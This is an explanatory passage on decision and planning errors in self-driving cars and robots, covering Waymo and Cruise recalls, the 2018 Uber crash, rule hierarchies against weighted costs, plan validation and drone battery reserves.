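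The fault behind Waymo's flood recall looks from the outside like a missing transition, because the cars could slow down for water without then stopping. A badly set cost function could have the same effect.

A trigger can also fire in the wrong context. In November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol units that were creating a traffic break, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind them. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

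Passing slow vehicles is normally sensible on a freeway. Hogan's commentary for the car website InsideEVs, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, argues that human drivers who have never seen a traffic break still hang back because they infer what the police want. Waymo has not said whether its software recognised the vehicles as police cars. If it did not, perception contributed to the error. The school-bus recall is a clearer example of a decision error. Stopped cars could set off again to make way for the bus, which is polite when the bus is an ordinary one but dangerous when a school bus is letting children off.

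### Switching back and forth

Suppose engineers repair the state machine by adding a transition from "enter" back to "wait". A cyclist is about five seconds away, and the estimated arrival time wavers between 4.9 and 5.1 seconds. The error is only a tenth of a second, but each change crosses the five-second threshold, so the car starts, brakes and starts again, and drivers behind it cannot tell what it will do.

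The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching in each direction. The car might switch to waiting when the cyclist is less than five seconds away, but go only when she is more than six seconds away. If the software scores its options, it can require a new option to beat the current one by a set margin.

Either remedy can delay a change that the car needs to make. Engineers can reduce this problem by requiring a margin only for changes to a less cautious behaviour, but they have to know which behaviour is less cautious, and that depends on where the car is. Stopping is the cautious choice before the stop line, but it may leave the car in front of oncoming traffic if the car is already halfway across the junction.

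### Two safe features, one unsafe car

Driving software often combines features that different teams develop and test separately. Suppose a car's tyres can supply an acceleration of up to 8 metres per second squared in any direction. An emergency-braking feature brakes at 6, and an evasive-steering feature accelerates the car sideways at 6. Each is within the limit, but using both at once would require √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5, so the car skids because its tyres can't supply that much.

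In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella, Nejati and colleagues (2018) searched for failures of this general kind in two versions of an industrial driving system. The system had four features: emergency braking, pedestrian protection, traffic-sign recognition and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Each feature issued its own commands, and an integration component selected which commands reached the vehicle. Four features can interact in 11 combinations of two or more.

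The program FITEST generated simulated scenes and created new ones from the most promising. It scored each scene on how much of the integration logic the scene exercised, how close the car came to breaking a safety requirement, and how close the integration component came to overriding a safe command with a less safe one. FITEST found more than twice as many interaction failures as either of two simpler searches, one guided by code coverage and the other by closeness to failure.

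The company's engineers confirmed that the failures came from real faults, which they had not found by analysing the features and their requirements. This is good evidence that reviewing features one at a time is not enough. The experiment didn't measure how often such failures happen on the road, because it compared search methods on one supplier's system in simulation. In a 2020 follow-up, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, largely the same team automatically repaired the failures in both versions in less than 16 hours.

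### Bugs in planning code

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2020) examined 16,851 commits, or saved code changes, in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving software systems. The study identified 499 bugs and sorted them by root cause, symptom and affected component. Planning was among the components with the most bugs. Incorrectly implemented algorithms were one of the most common root causes, and the symptoms included errors in speed control, lane position, turning, stopping and parking.

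In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai, He and colleagues (2025) analysed a larger set of 1,331 bug fixes from the same two projects. Repairs related to path planning were among the most common patterns.

Neither count measures danger, because a bug that stops the program from starting counts as much as one that sends a car into a junction, and a component that developers change often will have more fixes. The counts also leave out code that does what its developers intended when the intention was wrong. For example, if nobody wrote a rule for losing sight of a police officer, there is no faulty line to repair.

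### Obligations that outlast their visible cause

A police officer at a junction raises a hand, and a driver stops. A lorry then blocks the driver's view of the officer, but the driver must still wait until the officer waves them on. Software that chooses a behaviour only from the current contents of its world model will have no record of this duty once the officer is out of view.

The software therefore has to store the obligation and clear it only on a release:

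hold(t) = stop signal(t) or [hold(t − 1) and not release(t)]

Suppose the officer signals "stop" at second 0, the lorry blocks the view at second 2, and the junction looks clear at second 5. Under the rule "wait while an officer is signalling stop", the car is free to go after second 2 and moves off by second 5. Under the formula, "hold" became true at second 0 and no release has followed, so the car stays where it is.

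Waymo recalled its fleet in November 2026 over this kind of failure. According to AutoSpies, a car-news website, Waymo's filing for recall 26E-087 describes a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped on an officer's signal, then cross traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

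Waymo's crash report to NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same collision. It places the event in Austin, Texas, that month, but the published version leaves out the day. The Waymo car stopped where police were directing traffic, proceeded after the cross traffic had cleared, and collided with a passenger car. The report gives a speed of 8 miles per hour and lists property damage but no injuries.

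The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole fleet, according to Rivers. AutoSpies reported that Waymo began updating the software in mid-September. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished the update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. Waymo has not explained publicly how the new software retains an officer's signal.

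The officer and the other vehicle were both hidden from the car. Missing the vehicle was a limit of perception, since no sensor on the car could have detected it through the obstruction. But officers direct traffic partly because drivers cannot see everything, and the car would have avoided the collision if it had kept waiting, even without detecting the vehicle.

Losing the officer's instruction is harder to classify. As with the delivery robot's blind corners, the classification depends on which component the design requires to keep track of the signal. Engineers have to assign this task to one component explicitly, or each team may assume the other has handled it.

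A car that stores the obligation also has to recognise when it ends. The officer may wave the car on, hand over to a colleague, or walk away after the traffic lights start working again. Hogan also asks what a car should do when someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. If the software accepts too few events as ending the obligation, the car blocks the junction. A time limit would free it, but the original fault returns if the limit expires before the lorry has passed.

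The obligation also has to specify which movements it forbids. In November 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped for an officer who was directing traffic in a crosswalk, according to a crash report to NHTSA (2024). While the light was still red, the car reversed about one car length, and there was a collision involving a pickup truck. A rule that only prohibited entering the junction would have allowed the car to reverse.

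### When a stopped car is the hazard

When a system cannot continue its task, it performs a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops and what is around or beneath it, but designers often treat it as the safe default because it reduces the energy of a collision and gives the system time.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in traffic. According to Waymo's post that month, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added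 to the congestion.

The cars had identified the dark lights, so perception was not the main problem. The software chose to ask remote staff for help and wait, which works for one car but not for hundreds. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and cars normally send 15. If a power cut raises this to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait another ten minutes for an answer. Tests of one car at one dark junction would not find this fault. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

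Halted cars can also delay ambulances and fire engines. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026).

Pulling over clears the lane, but it can be far worse than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

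The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2024) investigated the accident for Cruise and its parent company, and the engineering firm Exponent did the technical analysis. The software made a perception error when it mistook the collision for an impact on the side of the car and failed to locate the woman underneath. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after what appeared to be a side impact, even though moving could be fatal if the software was wrong about the victim's position. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a similar crash.

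Staying put, the better choice for Cruise's car, would not suit every accident. In November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency crews lifted one side of the car, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The passenger went to hospital with moderate injuries. Rolling off the foot might have helped or caused more harm, and the public account does not establish whether the software had detected the foot. After contact with a person, the software cannot safely choose between staying and pulling over unless it has located that person.

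### Stopping for nothing and braking too late

A planner can also stop a car when nothing is in its way. Suppose a car 2 metres wide drives along the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, leaving 0.75 metres on each side. A cardboard box stands 0.1 metres outside the lane, so the car would pass it with 0.85 metres to spare. If the planner requires 1 metre of clearance and must keep the car in the centre of the lane, the car stops and remains stopped as long as the box is there.

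*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) looks for such faults as a security problem, since anyone can leave a box or a bicycle beside a road. Its tool, PlanFuzz, generates positions for harmless-looking objects and feeds them directly to the planning code, so sensor errors cannot cause a needless stop. It checks each decision against a "planning invariant", a condition that must hold in every such scene. For example, a stationary object that leaves the lane free must not make the car give up driving in that lane. PlanFuzz also measures how close the planner is to changing its decision and uses this distance to choose which positions to try next.

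PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown faults in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, and raised no false alarms. These planners are now several versions old, but researchers have continued to find unnecessary changes of plan. *Decictor* (2025) alters simulated scenes in ways that leave the best path open, then checks whether Apollo still takes it. In some scenes, Apollo chose a worse path.

The invariants work because the objects are harmless by construction. On the road, the software has to judge whether an object is harmless, and engineers who want fewer needless stops may make it slower to brake. Uber's test cars had such a delay in March 2018, when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona.

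The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would keep crossing.

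At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent and that the car could no longer steer around Herzberg. Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second in this situation, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over, to prevent violent braking at false alarms. After the delay, 0.2 seconds remained. The software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

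The changing labels were a perception error, but the one-second delay and the rule against braking hard once a collision was unavoidable were design decisions. So was the lack of any provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which made the wrong labels more dangerous. The NTSB judged that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety procedures contributed.

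A car travelling at 18 metres per second, or about 40 miles per hour, covers 18 metres during a one-second delay. If it instead brakes at 7 metres per second squared for that second, its speed falls to 11 metres per second and its kinetic energy falls to (11/18)² ≈ 37% of the original. The benefit would be somewhat smaller in practice because real brakes take a moment to reach full force. Still, late braking can make a collision less severe even if it can't prevent it. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed the software to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of the impact.

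## Ranking goals that conflict

Uber's one-second delay protected passengers from hard braking during false alarms, but it also postponed braking in a real emergency. Goals often conflict like this in driving, so the software needs a way to decide which one takes priority.

### Making way for a stopped school bus

A US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and other traffic has to wait. In the recall report that it filed with NHTSA in December 2025, Waymo described how its cars came to drive on too early:

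1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car was yielding, the software determined that it might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, such as a public bus.
3. The software concluded that the car should move in order to get out of the way.
4. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

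Each rule is sensible by itself, and Waymo's cars already had the feature that makes way for priority vehicles. The fault appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and the new method sometimes led it to conclude that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way. The ranking of the two rules may have been wrong for much longer, but it did no harm until both rules applied at once. Tests of the new prediction method alone could easily miss such a conflict, so developers also have to rerun old driving scenes after each change.

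The first event that Waymo traced to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the arm had retracted. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It is unclear whether this was the same event.

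Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing stopped school buses. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The repair changed the priority so that making way for other vehicles no longer outranks waiting for a school bus. This is more robust than correcting the prediction alone, because the car should wait while the lights are flashing even after a mistaken prediction that it is in the way. The repair may not have been sufficient, however. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations that led NHTSA to open a new inquiry in November 2026 happened after the repair.

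### Construction zones: a mixed case

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The company listed 13 cases of vehicles entering these zones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the cases do not all have the same cause.

Six of the 13 entries took place in Phoenix in April. The cars drove past ramp-closure signs that they had failed to recognise, so these were perception errors. The other seven took place in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said these cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Anywhere from zero to seven of the 13 entries could therefore have been decision errors.

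The repair suggests that ranking was part of the problem. In its original filing of 17 June, Waymo promised only that the software would get better at avoiding construction zones and at detecting when a car was inside one. In the amended filing of 2 July, it added that the new software ranks construction zones more appropriately against other freeway hazards. If recognition had been the only problem, Waymo would have had less reason to change the ranking, though it may have done so as a precaution. The new software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, which helps even if recognition remains uncertain.

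### Putting a price on each rule

Waymo has not published how its software balances conflicting goals. The two standard methods are a weighted sum and a strict ranking. A simplified school-bus example shows how they differ, using illustrative numbers that do not come from Waymo's code.

Optimising planners use a weighted sum as their cost function. For each rule, the sum adds the rule's weight, w, multiplied by how far an option violates the rule. For example, each second that the car has stood still might add 1, and passing an extended stop arm might add 20.

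| Time stopped | Cost of staying | Cost of going | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 | 20 | Stay |
| 19 s | 19 | 20 | Stay |
| 21 s | 21 | 20 | Go |

The car drives past the stop arm after 20 seconds. If the children take 15 seconds to get off, nothing goes wrong, so a test with a quick bus stop would miss the fault. A planner that looks ahead could make the car pass even sooner. If it predicts that the bus will stay for 40 seconds, the penalty for waiting is 40 and the car drives past immediately.

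Engineers could raise the penalty for passing the stop arm to 1,000, and the car would wait for almost 17 minutes. But it would also wait longer behind parked buses. If the software estimates a 5% chance that a parked bus is about to extend its arm, the expected penalty for passing rises from 0.05 × 20 = 1 to 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the car would wait 50 seconds behind an empty bus.

Weighted sums can also hide a conflict until another part of the software changes. Suppose the penalty for impeding a priority vehicle is 30. If the prediction method estimates a 10% chance that the stationary car is impeding the bus, the expected penalty for staying is 3, and the car waits. If a new method raises the estimate to 80%, the expected penalty for staying rises to 24. That exceeds the penalty of 20 for going, so the car goes immediately, even though the engineers have changed neither weight.

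### A strict order, and a car that waits for ever

Under a strict ranking, the software compares the options on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if they tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because a dictionary sorts words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. If "do not pass an extended stop arm" ranks above "avoid delay", the car stays where it is, however long it has waited.

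This strictness has a price. Suppose a van breaks down in a narrow lane beside a solid line, and the opposite lane is clear for a long way. The car has three rules, in this order:

- Do not collide with anything.
- Do not cross a solid line.
- Make progress.

If a self-driving car ranks the rule against crossing a lane line above the rule about making progress, it will wait forever behind a stopped van, because passing would violate the higher-ranked rule. If it used a weighted sum of penalties instead, the growing penalty for delay would eventually exceed the penalty for crossing the line, and the car would go round.

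*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) contains a similar case. Its planner ranked avoiding collisions first, keeping within the lane lines second, and maintaining speed last. When a lane change was the only way to avoid a collision, the planner crossed the dashed line. When stopping would also prevent the collision, it stopped instead, because maintaining speed ranked below keeping within the lane lines.

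Ranking the progress rule above the solid-line rule would free the car behind the van, but it would also let the car cross the line to save one second behind a slow cyclist. It is better to split the progress rule in two, so that "do not remain blocked by an obstacle" ranks above the solid-line rule and "avoid delay" ranks below it. Engineers can also rewrite the lane rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) discusses five possible paths around a broken-down vehicle. The best path leaves the lane and comes back, and the paper's ranking rejects paths that make similar progress but never return.

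### Breaking the rules as little as possible

When a car cannot satisfy every rule, minimum-violation planning searches for a plan that minimizes violations of the most important rules first, then of the less important ones. This requires a measure of how badly a plan breaks each rule, because a yes-or-no check would not distinguish a small violation from a large one.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues illustrate this with a speed limit of 45 kilometres per hour. One measure multiplies the time above the limit by the largest excess. A car that spends 4 seconds above the limit and reaches 55 scores 4 × 10 = 40, and one that spends 2 seconds above it and reaches 50 scores 2 × 5 = 10. A yes-or-no rule would give both the same score, so slowing down would not improve the score of a car that had already broken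 the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that cannot avoid a collision will then brake as hard as it can, which Uber's software did not do.

One way to find the least bad plan is to treat the search as a shortest-path problem, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) does. Each step of a route has a list of times, one for each priority level, showing how long the car violates rules at that level. The software adds up these times along each route and compares the totals, starting with the highest priority. If one route past the van totals 0 seconds in collision and 4 seconds outside the lane, and another totals 0 and 7, the software chooses the first.

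*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead proposes relaxing rules, starting with the lowest-ranked, until a path exists that satisfies the rest. In a scene with two parked vehicles, two stationary pedestrians and a moving car in the next lane, relaxing the minimum speed was enough for the self-driving car to follow all its other rules.

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) describes an early version of the method running on a real self-driving golf cart. The cart left its lane to overtake a stalled vehicle and then returned to the correct lane. Without the road rules, its best route to the goal would have cut through the oncoming lane.

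### Rulebooks

Nobody has to rank every pair of rules in advance. Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposed the rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority that may be incomplete. Two rules in a rulebook can have different ranks or the same rank, or engineers can leave the relation between them open. Plan x is at least as good as plan y under the following condition:

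for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y

They apply this to a car with an obstacle ahead and four possible paths.

| Path | Remains blocked | Leaves the lane | Passes or stops too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| C: pass outside the lane | No | Yes | No |
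| D: pass outside the lane by a longer route | No | Yes | No |

The rule against remaining blocked has the highest priority. Lane keeping and clearance both rank below it, with no order between them, and path length comes last. Paths B, C and D are better than A because they get the car past the obstacle, and C is better than D because it is shorter. But the rulebook does not rank B against C, since B violates clearance and C violates lane keeping. The car takes B if engineers rank lane keeping above clearance, and C if they rank clearance higher.

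A rulebook can deliberately leave some goals unranked. A regulator could set the most important priorities and leave the others to local authorities or manufacturers. Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that engineers can extend any rulebook to a complete ranking without contradicting its existing priorities. So a planner that needs a complete ranking can still use an incomplete rulebook.

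In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. One of the rules would be against scaring farm animals. The researchers argued that the priorities for safety and liability should come from public debate and regulation, not from engineers.

In one experiment, researchers made a self-driving car's planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching slowly. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. It needed 9.5²/(2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook that ranked the planner's goals treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more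 room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed.

Many people would reject that order, but they can do so only because it is explicit, which is the main argument for rankings. A reviewer can see that waiting for a school bus ranks above making way for other vehicles, and can object if the order is reversed. If the reviewer sees weights of 20 and 30 instead, they have to work out when one penalty will exceed the other, which depends on probabilities and durations that are not listed.

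### What tests of the two methods have found

With weights, the software needs to solve only one optimisation problem, and engineers can adjust the balance between two goals by changing a number. Weights also allow smooth trade-offs. A vehicle that strictly ranks lane keeping above comfort will brake or steer harshly to avoid crossing a line by a centimetre, while one that uses a weighted sum can accept the small crossing. However, Halder and colleagues point out that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios, which makes a complete set laborious to tune.

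In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck, tested how long a set of weights keeps making a weighted sum choose exactly the same plan as a strict ranking. They calculated which weights would do this at individual moments in simulated drives. No single set of weights worked at every sampled moment in any of 14 types of scene. In one drive behind a slow vehicle, which they checked every tenth of a second, suitable weights existed at 83 of 144 moments, but they still worked a tenth of a second later in only 9 of 82 cases.

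The usual advice is to weight safety much more heavily than traffic law, and traffic law much more heavily than comfort, for example 100:10:1. Hajieghrary and colleagues could calculate reliable weights for 11 types of scene, and in nine of them the weights were nearly equal or close to 2:1:1. A large gap between the weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to reproduce a ranking.

The formula for the penalty also matters. Suppose a car saves one second for each metre it strays over a line, and each second saved is worth 1. If the penalty for straying x metres is wx, the total to minimise is wx − x, which is lowest at x = 0 whenever w is above 1, so the car stays behind the line. If the penalty is wx², the total is lowest at x = 1/(2w). With a weight of 10 the car strays 5 centimetres, and with a weight of 100 it strays 5 millimetres. No finite weight reduces the distance to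 zero, because the squared penalty for a small enough violation is always less than the value of the time saved. Hajieghrary and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

Following a ranking exactly does not necessarily make driving safer. In the simulations, a strict ranking did better than an older planner with equal weights in 12 of 16 scenes, mostly because the car's outline overlapped less with other vehicles. But ordinary, unequal weights also did better than the older planner in 11 scenes. Violations of comfort rules under the strict ranking showed a median increase of 596% over the older planner. In a separate comparison over 11 scenes, specially calculated weights did better than the strict ranking in eight and worse in three, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the ranking picks the best plan at each moment, which doesn't guarantee the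 best drive overall.

The ranking was also slow, taking a median of 10.85 seconds per decision, compared with 1.14 seconds for a weighted sum. A car would need a decision in about 0.1 seconds, though both methods were unoptimised prototypes.

Halder and colleagues found a faster way to calculate a ranking by turning it into a special kind of weighted sum. They sort each violation into one of a limited number of levels, then combine the levels into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. With ten levels per rule, a plan that scores 0 for collisions, 3 for lane keeping and 9 for comfort becomes 039, and a plan that scores 0, 4 and 0 becomes 040. The software picks the lower number, 039, as a strict ranking would, because even the worst comfort score, 9, can't outweigh one level of lane keeping. The drawback is that two violations of different severity count as equal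 if they fall within the same level.

On 1,750 simulated traffic scenes, this method took an average of 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds for optimising one rule at a time. The slower method also failed to find a plan in 51.3% of the scenes, partly because the researchers' implementation discarded every random sample that did worse on a more important rule. When both methods found a plan, the plans were nearly equal in quality.

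### Good enough on one rule before the next

A strict ranking also causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 million if the car waits at a junction and 2 in 10 million if it goes. Waiting is less risky, and delay would count only if the risks were equal, so the car stays at the junction.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, solves this by giving each rule a threshold. If ρ is the risk of violating a rule and γ is the highest acceptable risk, the software compares only the excess:

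excess risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

With a threshold of 1 in a million, both options have an excess risk of zero, so they tie on collisions and the choice depends on the rule about delay. Each rule can have its own measure of risk, so engineers could use conditional value at risk for collisions and an average for comfort.

Thresholds also permit compromises that the other methods miss. Suppose a car can pass a parked vehicle in three ways: with 10 seconds of delay and no intrusion into the next lane, with 6 seconds of delay and 6 units of intrusion, or with no delay and 10 units of intrusion. If the car minimizes a weighted sum, with weights w for delay and 1 − w for intrusion, the sums are 10w, 6 and 10(1 − w). The first or the last is always 5 or less, so no weights select the compromise. A strict ranking also picks one of the extremes. But if intrusion ranks first and anything up to 6 units is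 acceptable, the first two options qualify, and the car takes the compromise because it has the shorter delay of the two.

Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and the right order of rules can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenes with rulebooks, sorts rules into groups that engineers can reorder for different driving contexts. It offers its own orders only as reference baselines.

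Adding a rule later is also risky. Censi and colleagues showed that a new rule is certain to preserve all existing preferences between plans only if it goes at the bottom of the rulebook. But a rule against passing a school bus's extended stop arm belongs near the top. Halder and colleagues rank moving aside for an ambulance just below avoiding collisions. If engineers added the school-bus rule at the bottom of that list, the car would move aside for an ambulance even if that meant passing the stop arm. If they put it higher, it could change the car's choices in scenes they had already tested.

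## Planning whole missions and tasks

A system can choose well at each moment and still run into danger over a whole task, because early steps limit what it can do later. A mission planner works out the steps in advance. The plan is usually a route for a self-driving car, and a sequence of different actions for a drone or a household robot, such as picking up a cup, filling it and watering a plant.

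### Preconditions and effects

A classical planner represents each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action starts, and its effects, which the action makes true. It can then work backwards from the goal. Suppose a household robot has to cook a potato and water a houseplant. Watering the plant requires a cup of water, so the planner adds a step to fill the cup. Cooking requires a potato in a pan and a lit burner under it, so the planner adds steps for those too.

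| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the potato in the pan | The pan is on the burner | The potato is in the pan |
| 2. Turn on the burner | The potato is in the pan | The burner is on and the potato cooks |
| 3. Fill the cup | The cup is empty | The cup contains water |
| 4. Water the plant | The cup contains water | The plant has water |

The plan achieves the goal, but it leaves the burner on while the robot is busy with the plant. The danger comes from a missing step, so an engineer who checked the four steps one at a time would find nothing wrong.

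The example simplifies a task from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which tests household robots in simulation. For safety, the original task requires the robot to turn off the burner within two steps of turning it on. The plan above breaks this requirement at step 4.

Adding "the burner is off" to the goal would not be enough, because the planner could still leave the burner on until the plant was watered. Some conditions have to hold at a particular moment. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and wipes the plate afterwards. The plate is clean at the end, but the apple has already touched the stains.

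A plan validator is a program that finds such errors by replaying the plan. Starting from the initial state, it checks each step's preconditions, applies the step's effects and compares the new state with a list of safety conditions. Finally, it checks whether the plan achieved the goal. Lu and colleagues attach each safety condition to a risky action and specify whether it applies before or after that action. For example, the stains must be gone before the apple goes on the plate, and the stove must be off at some point after the robot turns it on. They write these conditions in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems, so that a program can check them.

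Validating a plan is much easier than finding one, because the validator follows a single sequence instead of searching through many. For the same reason, validation covers less than model checking, which explores every sequence a system could produce. A validator also catches only the hazards on its list. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 causes of harm in household tasks, including wiping a hot burner with a cloth. Without that entry, its validator would have passed a plan that set the cloth on fire.

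### A drone that cannot get home

A plan can also fail because the planner underestimates the resources a later step will need. Suppose a drone has to survey a site 10 kilometres away. It uses 3% of its battery per kilometre on the way out and 25% on the survey, and the planner allows the same 3% per kilometre for the return. Because of a headwind, the drone uses 4.5% per kilometre on the way back.

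| | Battery in the plan | Battery with the headwind |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 100% | 100% |
| Arrival at the site | 70% | 70% |
| End of the survey | 45% | 45% |
| Arrival home | 15% | 0% |

The drone's position data were exact throughout, and its battery readings were correct. The error was in the assumed battery use for the return flight, which is a prediction and therefore part of the decision logic. A validator that used the same assumption would pass the plan and confirm that the drone would land with 15% of its battery left. Engineers therefore also need to replay a plan with less favourable values. Here the drone has 45% left after the survey and must fly 10 kilometres back, so the plan has no margin if the return uses 4.5% per kilometre or more.

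A reserve check compares the battery with everything the drone still has to do:

battery now ≥ cost of the remaining task + cost of returning + reserve

Suppose the operator requires a 15% battery reserve. The drone reaches the site with 70%, but it needs 85%: 25% for the survey, 45% for the return flight with the headwind, and 15% for the reserve. The check is still useful at this point because the drone can skip the survey and land with 25%, or limit the survey to 10% of the battery and land with 15%. After a full survey, it would have no reserve left when it got home.

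The point of no return is the last moment the drone can get home with its reserve intact. With the headwind, the drone reaches it at 45 + 15 = 60% battery, partway through the survey. The drone is no further from home than when it arrived, so a distance limit would not have stopped it. A check still based on 3% per kilometre would put the threshold at 30 + 15 = 45% and let the drone finish the survey.

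The check therefore needs an up-to-date estimate of how much battery the return will use. The drone can estimate the wind before it turns for home by comparing its airspeed with its speed over the ground. If it detects the headwind only on the way back, the check can still prevent a crash. After one kilometre of the return, it has 40.5% left, which is what the other nine will use, so it should look for a closer landing site. It would reach a site halfway home with 22.5% left.

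The planner can apply the same calculation before take-off:

furthest site = (100 − survey − reserve) / (cost per km out + cost per km back)

Without wind, this gives 60/6 = 10 kilometres, so the original plan used the whole margin. With a forecast of the headwind, it gives 60/7.5 = 8 kilometres, and the planner would have rejected the site.

### Language models as planners

Writing preconditions and effects for every object in a house is laborious, so many robotics developers now use language models as planners. Google DeepMind released one, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as a high-level brain for robots. The model receives video, sound, text and a list of tools that the developer has declared, such as navigation commands, and outputs a series of steps and tool calls. A vision-language-action network, which turns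 images and instructions into motor commands, then carries out the movements.

The planner also has to track whether each step has worked, since the next step may depend on it. Google DeepMind tested this by having the model place video frames in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100% complete. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more often than the competing models the company tested. Many of the wrong answers may have been close to the right band, but a planner that wrongly marks a step as complete may start the next one before its preconditions are met.

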